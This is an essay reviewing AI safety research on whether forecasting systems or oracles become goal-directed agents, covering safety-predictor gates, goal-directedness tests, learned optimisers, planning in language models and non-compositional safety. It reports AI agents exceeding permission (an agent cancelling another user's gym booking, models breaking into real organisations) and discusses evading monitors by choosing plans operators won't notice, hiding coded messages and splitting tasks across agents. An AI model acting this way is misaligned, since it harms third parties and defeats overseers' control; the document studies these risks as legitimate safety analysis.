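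The gate made all four models safer in the office tasks, though two completed noticeably less of the work. In the household tasks, only Gemini improved. The gate also multiplied token use by 6.3 in the office tasks and by 3.2 in the household tasks.

Optional advice had smaller effects on the office safety scores, raising two and lowering two. The agents consulted the predictor in only 25% to 47% of office runs, depending on the model, and in at most 16% of household runs. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower than without access to a predictor. Forecasts can't have caused that drop, so chance may explain some of the other household differences, such as the same model's 1.5-point drop with the gate.

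Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven predictors identified risks in recorded runs, both in the current action and in later ones. Several predictors missed many more of the risks in later actions than in the current one, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are safe. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that always outputs "safe" is 95% accurate but identifies none of the risks.

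They then altered the gate's feedback to Qwen in the office tasks. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Zhao and colleagues take such results as evidence that agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions. But the predictor's verdict on each action stayed the same, so the gate could still block risky actions, and the agent only had less information about how to fix them. When the researchers reversed the verdicts too, the safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets very little done has fewer chances to break the rules.

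In another test, the researchers replaced the predictions with the results of running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Qwen scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for task completion, slightly below its scores with ordinary predictions. Reliable information about an action's immediate result did not improve the safety of this agent, which still broke rules later in the task.

Records of individual runs suggest some reasons. In one office task, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish a document, and published it without checking further. In a household task involving pouring water, the agent tried a suggested precaution, couldn't carry it out, and went back to pouring.

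## Testing whether a trained predictor has goals of its own

All four mechanisms can work when the predictor has no goals, and most of the safer designs require it to have none. Developers can't check this by reading a network with billions of parameters the way they could read a short program, so they need some kind of test.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

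The main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and heads left or right, but it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that heads right gets it 70% of the time. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, the mouse starts heading left. It also reverses direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

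The experimenter can then find out what the mouse's goal is. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops adapting altogether. A system that kept adapting even then would be doing so for some reason other than the effects of its choice.

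The result depends on whether the test includes the process that made the system. If a heater started to cool the room, its thermostat would behave as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues classify most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because their parameters stay frozen after training.

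This matters for the town that tried three footbridge forecasters and kept the one that always announced 1. A test of that forecaster alone would find no agent. But if donors had ignored the forecasts, the town would have kept the one that announced 0.6. The selection process adapted to the forecasts' influence, and the fixed forecaster is the result. A large language model is easier to test after training because it can adapt to a change described in its prompt.

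Kenton and colleagues used their method to question a proposal for making recommender systems safer by rewarding them for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Changing those opinions would then not increase the reward. But developers usually fit such a model to past clicks, including those of people whose opinions had already been changed by recommendations. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the trained recommender. Under this interpretation of the proposal, the recommender influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

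They also tested a common reinforcement learning design that resembles the courier company. A "critic" estimates the reward for each action, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's only objective is to minimise its squared error, but the method still identifies it as a decision-maker because its best estimates would change if actions had different effects.

### Tracking the truth and steering it

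Kenton and colleagues don't apply their test to public forecasts, so this example is an inference from their definition. Suppose nobody reads the footbridge forecasts and 30% of campaigns succeed. An honest forecaster announces 0.3. Then the town starts publishing the forecasts, and the chance of success becomes f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest forecaster moves to 0.6, and one that optimizes its Brier score moves to 1. Both have adapted to a change in their influence, so the simple version of the test doesn't distinguish them.

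A better experiment changes the influence but keeps the accurate forecast the same, as in the first three rows of the table, where the accurate forecast is always 0.6.

| Chance of success | Honest forecast | Forecast with the best Brier score | Forecast that most helps the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, whatever the forecast | 0.6 | 0.6 | none, as forecasts have no effect |
| 0.42 + 0.3p | 0.6 | 0.675 | 1 |
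| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

An honest forecaster keeps predicting 0.6 as the influence grows, while one that steers moves away from that number. The last row distinguishes two motives for steering. A forecaster whose only goal is a good score now predicts certain failure, while one whose goal is the footbridge still predicts certain success.

This experiment works less well when several forecasts would be accurate. The newspaper's forecaster could print 0.1 or 0.95 for the bank and be right either way, so a preference between them wouldn't show up as an error. The tester would have to change something else, such as how predictable a bank run is. If an alarming forecast led to failure 85% of the time instead of 95%, a forecaster whose goal was a good score would switch to 0.1, while one whose goal was for the bank to fail would print 0.85. But a forecaster that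 simply refits its last answer could also end up at 0.85 if it started from an alarming figure, so the tester would also need to try several starting points.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in treating something as having goals when this helps us predict what it does. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random.

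For a system π that picks one of n options d in situation s, the score is

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where the average runs over the choices that π actually makes. The model π_β gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected U). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best option. Varying β allows for agents that pursue a goal incompetently. Among all the ways of choosing that reach a given expected utility, π_β is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

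Suppose a mouse can see which of two squares holds the cheese and goes there 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also goes there 80% of the time, and its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

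You can't tell much from one score about which goal a system has. For example, the courier company's human dispatchers choose route A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. No utility function can give them a score above 0.201. Saving fuel gives 0.194 and making parcels late gives 0.197. These scores are close because the slow routes also use less fuel. To learn which explanation is right, the company would have to see what the dispatchers choose when the slowest route uses the most fuel.

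The same problem arises with forecasts. Suppose a forecaster may print only 0.6 or 1 for footbridge campaigns with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. An honest forecaster always prints 0.6, which is worse for the campaign, so it scores 0.69, the same as a forecaster trying to make the campaigns fail. If we add an equal number of campaigns where the choice is between 0.2 and 0.6, the honest forecaster still prints 0.6, now the more helpful figure, and its score over the whole set falls to 0. A forecaster that always prints the higher figure scores 0.69 on the same set. The score can therefore distinguish predicting outcomes from steering them, but only over a suitable mix of cases. If U rewards accuracy instead of success, the honest forecaster gets the top score again.

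When the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score, so the result depends heavily on which functions are in the set. If the set includes every function of the system's own outputs, any system that always gives the same answer to the same input gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very insightful. If the set leaves out the system's actual goal, the score can be misleadingly low. They state that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not evidence that the system has no goals.

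One test of the method used a simulated grid with a cliff, where the best policies head for a goal region. When the goal was one square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for goal-directedness toward the true reward. When the goal was three squares, it scored 16.8, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When a neural network instead searched for the utility function that best fit the policy, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the true one explained its behavior well.

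For the one-square goal, the search found a function with an average score of 34.3 but missed the true reward, which scored 37.8. Because the search can miss better explanations, it gives only a lower limit on a system's goal-directedness. A developer who wants to show that a predictor has no goals needs an upper limit.

According to one theorem in the paper, if a system's decisions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the system is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. A tester can then look for distant goals by studying near effects. But the goal-directedness score covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system, and two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

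### Agency and the choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid choices of this kind. They take an agent to have four properties, and claim that whether a system has each one depends on a choice by the observer:

- **A boundary.** We can count a person's walking stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
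- **Being the source of its actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, but a causal model can answer this question differently depending on which variables it includes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of their own method.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Only a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, can rule such goals out.
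- **Adaptation.** A program that gives different outputs for different inputs is adapting in one sense. In another sense it is a fixed rule that never changes.

A finding that a predictor has no goals is incomplete unless the tester also specifies where they drew the system's boundary, which outcomes and utility functions the test covered, and what counted as adapting. For example, the courier company's forecaster could pass if the boundary included only the forecaster, but fail if it also included the monthly refit.

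Kenton and colleagues show how a poorly chosen causal diagram can lead to a false conclusion. If a diagram of an actor and critic shows only the critic as a decision-maker, someone analysing it would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. This is wrong because the actor picks actions using the critic's estimates. Their method identifies the actor as a decision-maker too, and a coarser diagram that treats the pair as one agent also leads to the right conclusion.

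*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. This seems too pessimistic if it means that testing is pointless, because speed also depends on a frame of reference and we can still measure it. Once a tester has chosen the campaigns and the outcome of interest, whether a forecaster moves from 0.6 to 1 as its influence grows is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. They also call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

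### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes one way training could produce a network with a goal that a test might find. Gradient descent is a search, but the networks it produces, such as image classifiers, don't usually search for anything. Training could also produce a network that runs its own search, with its own criterion for a good result. The paper calls gradient descent the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser, and warns that safety properties of the base optimiser may not transfer to the mesa-optimiser.

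A search inside a predictor can be harmless. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a network might search for good moves and report the best one. That search evaluates moves in an imagined game, and the goal of winning belongs to the simulated player, much as a simulated dispatcher's goals belong to the dispatcher. A search becomes dangerous when the network is searching over its own answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a model that had learned to search could choose between predictions by their expected score. In the footbridge example, such a model would announce 1.

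Training a network on old records can't rule out that it will use its forecasts to steer results. The results of past campaigns are already fixed, so no forecast can change them. A network that reports the true probability and one that picks the answer with the best expected score therefore give the same answers and get the same loss. They differ only after deployment, when donors start to read the forecasts. Since training neither rewards steering nor removes it, the kind of network it produces depends on which one gradient descent finds more easily.

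There are good reasons to expect an honest predictor rather than one that steers. To steer, a network needs a model of its own influence, which doesn't lower the loss on old records. Demski's argument that training doesn't reward an answer for its effect on later questions also applies. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues add that a persistent goal takes many coordinated choices, which are unlikely to arise by chance. But a network with a general routine for finding the best-scoring answer might need little more than a description of its situation to start steering, and a large language model's training data can include such descriptions. So these arguments make a steering predictor less likely but don't rule it out. They also apply only to training on fixed records, not to a developer who selects predictors by their results in use.

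### Goal-seeking hypotheses

A commenter on Demski's Predict-O-Matic story described another route, through the theories that a predictor considers. The comment begins with a machine that has no goals. Each day it predicts whether A or B will happen. Its predictions of A come true 99% of the time, and its predictions of B always come true. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect and that the chance of B is the same every day. It estimates this chance from past days and predicts B that often. But if it predicts B with frequency q, B happens with frequency q + 0.01(1 − q), which is slightly higher, so the estimate keeps rising until the machine always predicts B.

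A steady drift toward one outcome is poor evidence that a predictor has a goal unless the tester also varies the effects of its predictions. The machine might appear to be working toward B, but it would end up always predicting A if predictions of B were the ones that failed 1% of the time.

The commenter's more worrying case concerns a Bayesian predictor that, like the one in AIXI, weighs many hypotheses. Some of these might describe an intelligent agent with aims of its own. Such a hypothesis could gain weight by predicting correctly for years, and then make one prediction that the agent designed to have irreversible effects. The predictor would reduce the hypothesis's weight afterwards, but that could be too late. If the prediction made itself true, the hypothesis would even gain weight. The commenter thought that a very powerful predictor would tend to come across such hypotheses, because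 it would consider the possibility that some agent is running our world as a simulation. An agent who wanted to influence the predictor's output could exploit this.

Suppose an honest hypothesis and a goal-seeking one make the same predictions, and the goal-seeking one starts with a millionth of the honest one's weight. Bayesian updating multiplies both weights by the same factor after each prediction, so the ratio never changes. Years of good behaviour raise the goal-seeking hypothesis's weight only relative to hypotheses that predict worse.

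A goal-seeking hypothesis also gains little from making its own predictions come true while its weight is small. Suppose the honest hypothesis gives some event a probability of 0.5 and the goal-seeking one gives it 0.99, which would be accurate if the machine published it. The machine nearly always publishes 0.5, and the event then happens half the time. Over two typical rounds, one with the event and one without, the ratio of the goal-seeking hypothesis's weight to the honest one's falls to about a twenty-fifth of what it was.

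The danger therefore depends on the starting weight given to each hypothesis. Solomonoff's rule favours short programs, so a goal-seeking hypothesis would be a serious problem if it were the shorter way to describe the data, but nobody has shown that it would be. It is also unclear how much of this applies to neural networks, which don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* mathematically models a network as a combination of sub-agents, but it defines each sub-agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with its logarithmic score as its utility. An honest forecaster is also an agent by that definition, so the model can't be used to determine whether a network contains anything that steers outcomes towards a goal.

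If a goal-seeking hypothesis did gain influence, behavioural tests might miss it. Its predictions would match those of an honest hypothesis until it acted on its goal, so a tester would have to look inside the network.

### Planning inside language models

Researchers have started looking in language models for information about words the models haven't yet written. Training on text allows some preparation for later words, because a model computes internal values at each token that its later computations can use. Reducing the loss on a later token therefore also adjusts the computation at earlier ones, so this training is not fully myopic within a text. But the training text is fixed, so the model's prediction for one word doesn't change the next word. The model can reduce its loss by preparing its own later calculations, but not by making the text easier to predict.

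*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) considers two explanations for why a model's internal values might help with later tokens. One, which it calls pre-caching, is that the model computes something of no present use because it will need it later. The other, breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the present token also happens to help with later ones. The paper compares ordinary models with models trained so that losses on later tokens could not adjust earlier computations. It finds little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, but pre-caching becomes more important in larger models.

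*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, internal features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. Suppressing one of these features and adding another at that point changed the word at the end of the second line, but the same changes at other positions did not. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial assistant that was trained further after its initial training on text, so this doesn't show what prediction alone produces.

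Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. They count something as a plan only if the model represents a future word, and this representation both causes the model to write that word and affects which words it writes before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were better at this. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

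A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. In the 2026 workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal values at the line break in three families of models. When they replaced those values, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. Other models may keep the information elsewhere. The paper cites steering experiments in which most open models of up to 30 billion parameters kept it at the last word of the line. *What's the Plan?*, a separate study, changed the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models by steering their internal values.

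Most of this planning is short-range. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a probe's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time for the next two steps of a model's reasoning. Planning extended further only in tasks with a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that planning falls off sharply with distance, although its models became more predictable as the context grew. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained only to predict the next token still prepared for distant ones when a path-finding task required it.

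*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing for goals about an environment. The researchers had a language model navigate a grid toward a goal square and examined its moves and internal activations. The activations contained a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves mostly agreed with this map. When the model reasoned before moving, its activations shifted from representing the map toward representing its choice of next move. The map shows that a model can represent a goal it was given, but because the researchers set the task, it doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own.

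A planned rhyme is even weaker evidence of a goal about the world. The model passes the behavioural test in a narrow sense, because when researchers replace the planned word, it builds the line toward the new one. But it is steering only its own text. To show a goal about the world, a tester would have to vary the text's effect on its readers, and the rhyme experiments varied only the model's internal values. Suppose a model learned that people who read its couplets about rabbits tend to buy rabbits. If it then wrote more of these couplets, while the request and its evidence about what makes a good couplet stayed the same, that would suggest it had a goal of getting people to own rabbits.

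## Whether a certificate for the predictor carries over to the system

Suppose the courier company's forecaster passes every test. Its forecasts are accurate, its developers never rewarded it for influencing events, and researchers who searched its network for a goal found none. These results are a component certificate, meaning evidence about one part of a system that was gathered without considering the rest. An insurer might want to know whether the whole delivery operation is free of goals. A short argument suggests that no component certificate could settle that question.

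### The negative argument

1. A predictor that accurately forecasts the effects of every available action allows a nearly best choice for any goal, since the loss is at most 2d when every forecast is within d of the truth.
2. A selector of a few lines can supply the goal, and anyone with access to the predictor can add one without changing the predictor.
3. The same predictor can therefore be part of a goal-directed system or a harmless one, and every fact about the predictor alone is the same in both cases.
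4. So no fact about the predictor alone rules out an agentic system.

The conclusion is slightly too broad, because a fact about the predictor can contradict one of the premises. For example, a program that only prints the times of high tide won't turn any selector into a capable agent. Someone who wants the certificate to carry over therefore has to deny a premise, and denying any of them has drawbacks.

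One option is to ask the predictor only narrow questions. A tide table doesn't forecast the effects of actions, so a selector that used it would need another source for that knowledge. A narrow predictor also limits what the agent can do. The courier company's system can route parcels around a closed road, but it can't plan a response to a lawsuit. However, narrow predictors are less useful, because people mostly want advanced predictors for questions about actions, such as which treatment would work. Narrowness is also hard to preserve, because a scaffold can combine narrow answers, for example by planning a day's deliveries from forecasts for single legs.

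Making the predictor less accurate may not help, because a selector can still find the best option if the predictor ranks the options correctly. Suppose a forecaster shrinks every figure toward one half, so that routes with true chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get 0.54, 0.51 and 0.48. The largest error is 0.36, so the 2d bound guarantees almost nothing, but the selector still picks the best route every time. Adding fresh random noise to each answer doesn't help much either, since a scaffold can send the same query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth. To stop a saboteur, the errors must scramble the order and persist across repeated queries, but such errors also make the forecaster unreliable for honest users.

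The company could also restrict who uses the predictor and for what. Suppose it allows only 20 plans a day to be compared, drawn at random from those its staff would have proposed. Picking the best of the 20 makes a disastrous plan at most 20 times as likely as before. But a guarantee that depends on such restrictions isn't about the predictor alone, so choosing this option means accepting the conclusion. The company also loses whatever the forbidden uses were worth. In the forum thread *what are the risks of an oracle ai*, "What would you do next with that oracle?" was the reply to someone who wondered how a system that only outputs predictions could go rogue.

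The argument shows that someone could build an agentic system around a certified predictor, but not that everyone who uses the predictor will end up with one.

### Acting on an oracle's answers

Commenters debated this under the forum post about the original Scientist AI paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One claimed that the system is an agent if you act on its advice in any way. Another answered that a model's training, not its use, determines whether it is an agent.

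Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, gave the fullest reply, posting as mattmacdermott. He took the claim to be that either nobody acts on an oracle's outputs or the oracle is as much an agent as any other system, which he thought was clearly false. He argued that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are the ones that will cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them. If people change how they respond, an agent's outputs have to change to still cause those outcomes, while an oracle's can stay the same because they only have to be true.

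Suppose a manager at the courier company starts sending vans down whichever road has the lower figure. An adviser who wanted the parcels to arrive would swap the figures, giving the bridge 0.7 and the ring road 0.9, so that the manager would pick the bridge. The forecaster doesn't change its figures, so MacDermott is right that the manager's acting on them doesn't make the forecaster an agent.

However, the reply covers only resistance from whoever controls the selector. If residents park lorries across the bridge to keep the vans out, the dispatch program sends the vans round the ring road. Together, the predictor and the dispatch program overcome the residents' resistance, although nobody designed the forecasts to do that.

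An oracle's accurate answers can also take resistance into account. Suppose one plan would work 90% of the time if nobody interfered, but there is an 80% chance that the operators notice it and stop it. Its overall chance of success is 18%. Another plan would work only 60% of the time without interference, but the operators would notice and stop it only 10% of the time, so its overall chance is 54%. An oracle with no aim of deceiving anyone would truthfully report both figures, and a selector that compares only these figures would pick the plan that the operators are unlikely to notice.

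MacDermott set self-fulfilling predictions aside in a footnote, so his reply doesn't cover the newspaper's forecaster. He also accepted that a scaffold with a feedback loop could produce dangerous agency in the same way as reinforcement learning over long horizons. He was much less worried about an oracle that only outputs plans, though the commenter he was debating thought this only "plausibly but not certainly" right. A fixed plan is a poor agent in one respect, since it can't adapt if a crane blocks the street at 9:10 unless the planner allowed for one.

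Another comment compared the situation to the philosopher John Searle's story of the Chinese room, in which a man who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following a rule book. Some philosophers reply that the man and the book together understand Chinese. The comment suggested that a model and a way of using it might similarly be an agent together, even if we wouldn't call either one an agent separately.

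The courier company fits this description. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues and lists three conditions for "functional agency". A system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relationship changes. The dispatch program has no model of the roads and the forecaster never issues a command, so only the pair meets all three conditions.

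Miehling and colleagues argue that developers who focus on individual models will underestimate the abilities and risks of the systems built from them. They treat functional agency as a matter of degree, so their definition can also show how much agency a particular scaffold adds.

MacDermott agreed that people can turn an oracle into an agent, but still disagreed with Raymond D, who had raised the example of the chess classifier, about how easily this happens by accident. Raymond D thought it happens easily once any consistent causal path connects the oracle's outputs to the world, even without a feedback loop. Raymond D also thought that developers can choose to create agents, but that it is less clear they can easily avoid creating them. Another commenter added that an oracle would probably be fine if a random process linked its answers to the world, but that many people want to use the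 answers in very obvious ways.

Sorting a spreadsheet could be enough to make the system goal-directed. Suppose the courier company has no dispatch program, and an office worker pastes the forecasts for routes A, B and C into a spreadsheet each morning. The drivers take whichever route is in the top row. If the rows are in random order, the vans arrive on time 60% of the time, the average of the three routes' chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. One day the office worker sorts the rows by forecast, highest first, because it looks tidier. The vans now take route A and arrive on time 90% of the time, and when roadworks cut route A's chance to 0.2, they switch to route B.

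The path from the spreadsheet to the vans was just as consistent before the sorting as after it, so a consistent path isn't enough to make an agent. Something also has to favour one outcome over another. But the example supports Raymond D's broader worry, because much ordinary software sorts and ranks by default, and the office worker didn't intend to build a selector.

People will also build agents from oracles on purpose. In a different thread, David Krueger, who led the study of population-based training, suggested that developers who avoid reinforcement learning and similar schemes probably won't get agents for a long time. Ediz Ucar answered that simple scaffolding around a perfect oracle would be enough to make an agent, much as Tallinn had told Karnofsky. Krueger replied that he had meant to include deliberate scaffolding among the things to avoid. He also conceded that someone else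 will get agents even if one developer avoids them by abstaining.

### Whether good properties survive assembly

An older dispute concerned systems made entirely of well-behaved parts. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a method called capability amplification. A person receives a hard question, splits it into easier ones, and gives these to many copies of an AI assistant. The developers then train a new assistant to imitate the answers the person produces with this help. The person uses copies of the new assistant to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano hoped that each assistant would keep trying to help its operators as its abilities grew.

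The hope is that this works like a proof by induction. If the person's helpers have the good property, the person working with them should have it too, and so should a faithful imitation of the whole group. Each new assistant is only slightly more capable than the last, so developers don't have to make an extremely powerful system safe in one step.

Yudkowsky wrote a challenge to this proposal in March 2018, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies inserted. He granted that an exact imitation of a person would be as trustworthy as that person. But he thought it was a lot to expect an inexact imitation to stay both clever and good when many copies of it were combined into an enormous bureaucracy, which he compared to the Chinese room. More generally, he complained that Christiano's answers to one difficulty seemed to make others worse, and that he couldn't see any concrete set-up in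 which every part of the scheme worked at the same time.

Suppose an office employs clerks who each look at two numbers for a minute, pass on the higher one with its label, and forget both. Every clerk is honest, and none learns what the numbers mean. Seven such comparisons are enough to find the highest of eight numbers. If the numbers are the forecaster's estimates of how much each of eight plans would delay a rival's parcels, the office picks the most effective sabotage plan. The clerks' harmlessness therefore doesn't carry over to the office, although their honesty does, because its answer really is the highest of the eight.

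So Christiano's induction needs a property that carries over from the parts to the whole system, and not every property does. "Always passes on the higher number" is easy to prove for any number of clerks. "Tries to help the operators" is much harder, because a clerk who sees only a small piece of the work may be unable to tell what would help.

Rare failures can also add up. Suppose the person splits a question into ten parts, each assistant does the same with its part, and the splitting goes three levels deep. That takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 answers. If each is acceptable 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all of them are acceptable is only 33%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to about 99.7%. But copies of the same network tend to make the same mistakes, and voting doesn't correct a mistake that all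 three copies share.

The part of Yudkowsky's objection about imitation is weaker now, because models trained on text imitate human writing far better than they did in 2018. This doesn't settle whether the good property survives, because a learner that can imitate people this well may also be powerful enough to contain an optimiser with its own goal. The induction would then fail at its first step.

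### Components that are safe only apart

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result about capabilities. Two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden capability may be able to reach it together. The smallest example has three capabilities, one of which is forbidden and requires both of the others. Suppose one of the courier company's programs can work out which customers are away from home, and another can work out which parcels contain jewellery. Together they can list the absent customers whose parcels contain jewellery, which a burglar could use.

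The result depends on some capability requiring two others together. If every capability required only one other, we could trace any route to the burglars' list back to a single starting capability. One of the two programs would have that capability and could follow the whole route alone, so it would have failed the test.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* concludes that developers who validate components separately and then combine them have no formal guarantee for the system, however carefully they design the parts. This is right if they only check the components separately. In this model, though, they could also check what all the components can reach together. Extra capabilities never make anything harder to reach, so if the whole collection can't reach the forbidden capability, no smaller group can. But this check requires a complete list of capabilities, which nobody has for a large language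 model.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a limit on what even a stricter test of each component can do. Suppose sender 1 transmits dangerous instructions in a code that only receiver 1 can read and carry out, while sender 2 and receiver 2 do the same in a different code. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, because neither receiver can read the message. A test that approves both members of every safe pair must therefore approve all four programs, including sender 1 and receiver 1, which are dangerous together.

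A developer can still have a reliable test by rejecting more programs than necessary. Rejecting both senders would prevent the harm but would also rule out two harmless pairs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* adds that monitoring each agent separately doesn't solve the problem, because agents can split a dangerous program into pieces and each monitor checks only one.

### What a certificate can cover

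Developers can still certify some useful facts about a predictor, including how they trained it. An inspector can read the training code and records to confirm that nobody selected a version for its effects in use. This supports the claim that training gave the predictor no incentive to steer outcomes. It doesn't establish what the network learned, and it no longer applies if someone retrains the predictor differently.

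They can also certify how a predictor answers within a stated domain. If deliveries on a route succeed about half the time, measuring the success rate to within 0.05 takes roughly 400 deliveries. Measuring the rate of rare disasters takes far more. A run of 3,000 deliveries without an accident shows, with 95% confidence, only that accidents happen less than about once in 1,000 deliveries. If all the deliveries took place in summer, they provide little evidence about deliveries in snow.

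*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) dismisses claims about safe components as "merely technical artifice" when they come without a context of use. AUC is the ranking measure that improved in the hospital example while more patients died. The dismissal is right about safety. The paper holds that a safety claim covers every foreseen state of the system and its environment, given a set of stated assumptions, and that evidence can refute such a claim but never establish it absolutely. The dismissal goes too far if it also covers accuracy, since someone can check a forecaster's accuracy on summer deliveries.

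A conditional guarantee makes those assumptions explicit. It has the form "if the surroundings meet these conditions, the system has this property". For the courier company, the forecaster's developer could promise that on weekdays without snow, its estimate for each of the three roads is within 0.05 of the true chance that a van sent that way arrives on time. The company would promise to meet these conditions:

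- The dispatch program can issue only three commands, which send a van over the bridge, round the ring road or through the old town.
- It always chooses the road with the highest estimate.
- Nobody outside the company sees the estimates before the van arrives.
- The company uses the version that the developer tested, and repeats the tests after any refit.

If both sides of the contract hold, every van takes one of the three roads, and its chance of arriving on time is within 0.10 of the best available. The contract limits what the system can do in pursuit of punctuality, but it doesn't establish that the system has no goal, since the system is goal-directed by design.

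Suppose the company connects the dispatch program to the city's emergency line so that drivers can report hazards, and rewrites the program to compare every sequence of commands it can issue. One sequence reports a false gas leak near the bridge, waits for the police to clear the traffic, and then sends the van across. The forecaster correctly gives this plan 0.97, compared with 0.9 for simply taking the bridge, so the dispatch program picks it. The forecaster is as accurate as before, and the 2d bound still holds over the longer list of plans. But the change has broken the first condition, so the contract no longer offers protection.

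Something similar has already happened to a user of a personal agent. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, relate an ABC News report about an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who owned a reservation, and it tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't. Nobody had listed cancelling other people's reservations as an available action or prevented the agent from doing it.

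Claude has had much more training than a pure predictor, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the surroundings. Lu and Bengio describe three incidents in which the effects of training and surroundings are easier to separate. Anthropic's models had instructions describing a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online, and the models broke into three real organisations. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The false assumption about the surroundings made the break-ins possible, but how far they went also depended on the model.

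### Duties for models and duties for systems

The European Union's AI Act also separates models from systems. A model becomes a system only when someone adds components, such as a user interface. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and tell companies that build on it about its abilities and limits. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

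The provider of a high-risk system has other duties. It must manage the system's risks throughout the system's life, keep it accurate, and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how it works. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems for hiring staff or assessing credit. A hospital's survival model would probably be high-risk if doctors used it to decide treatment.

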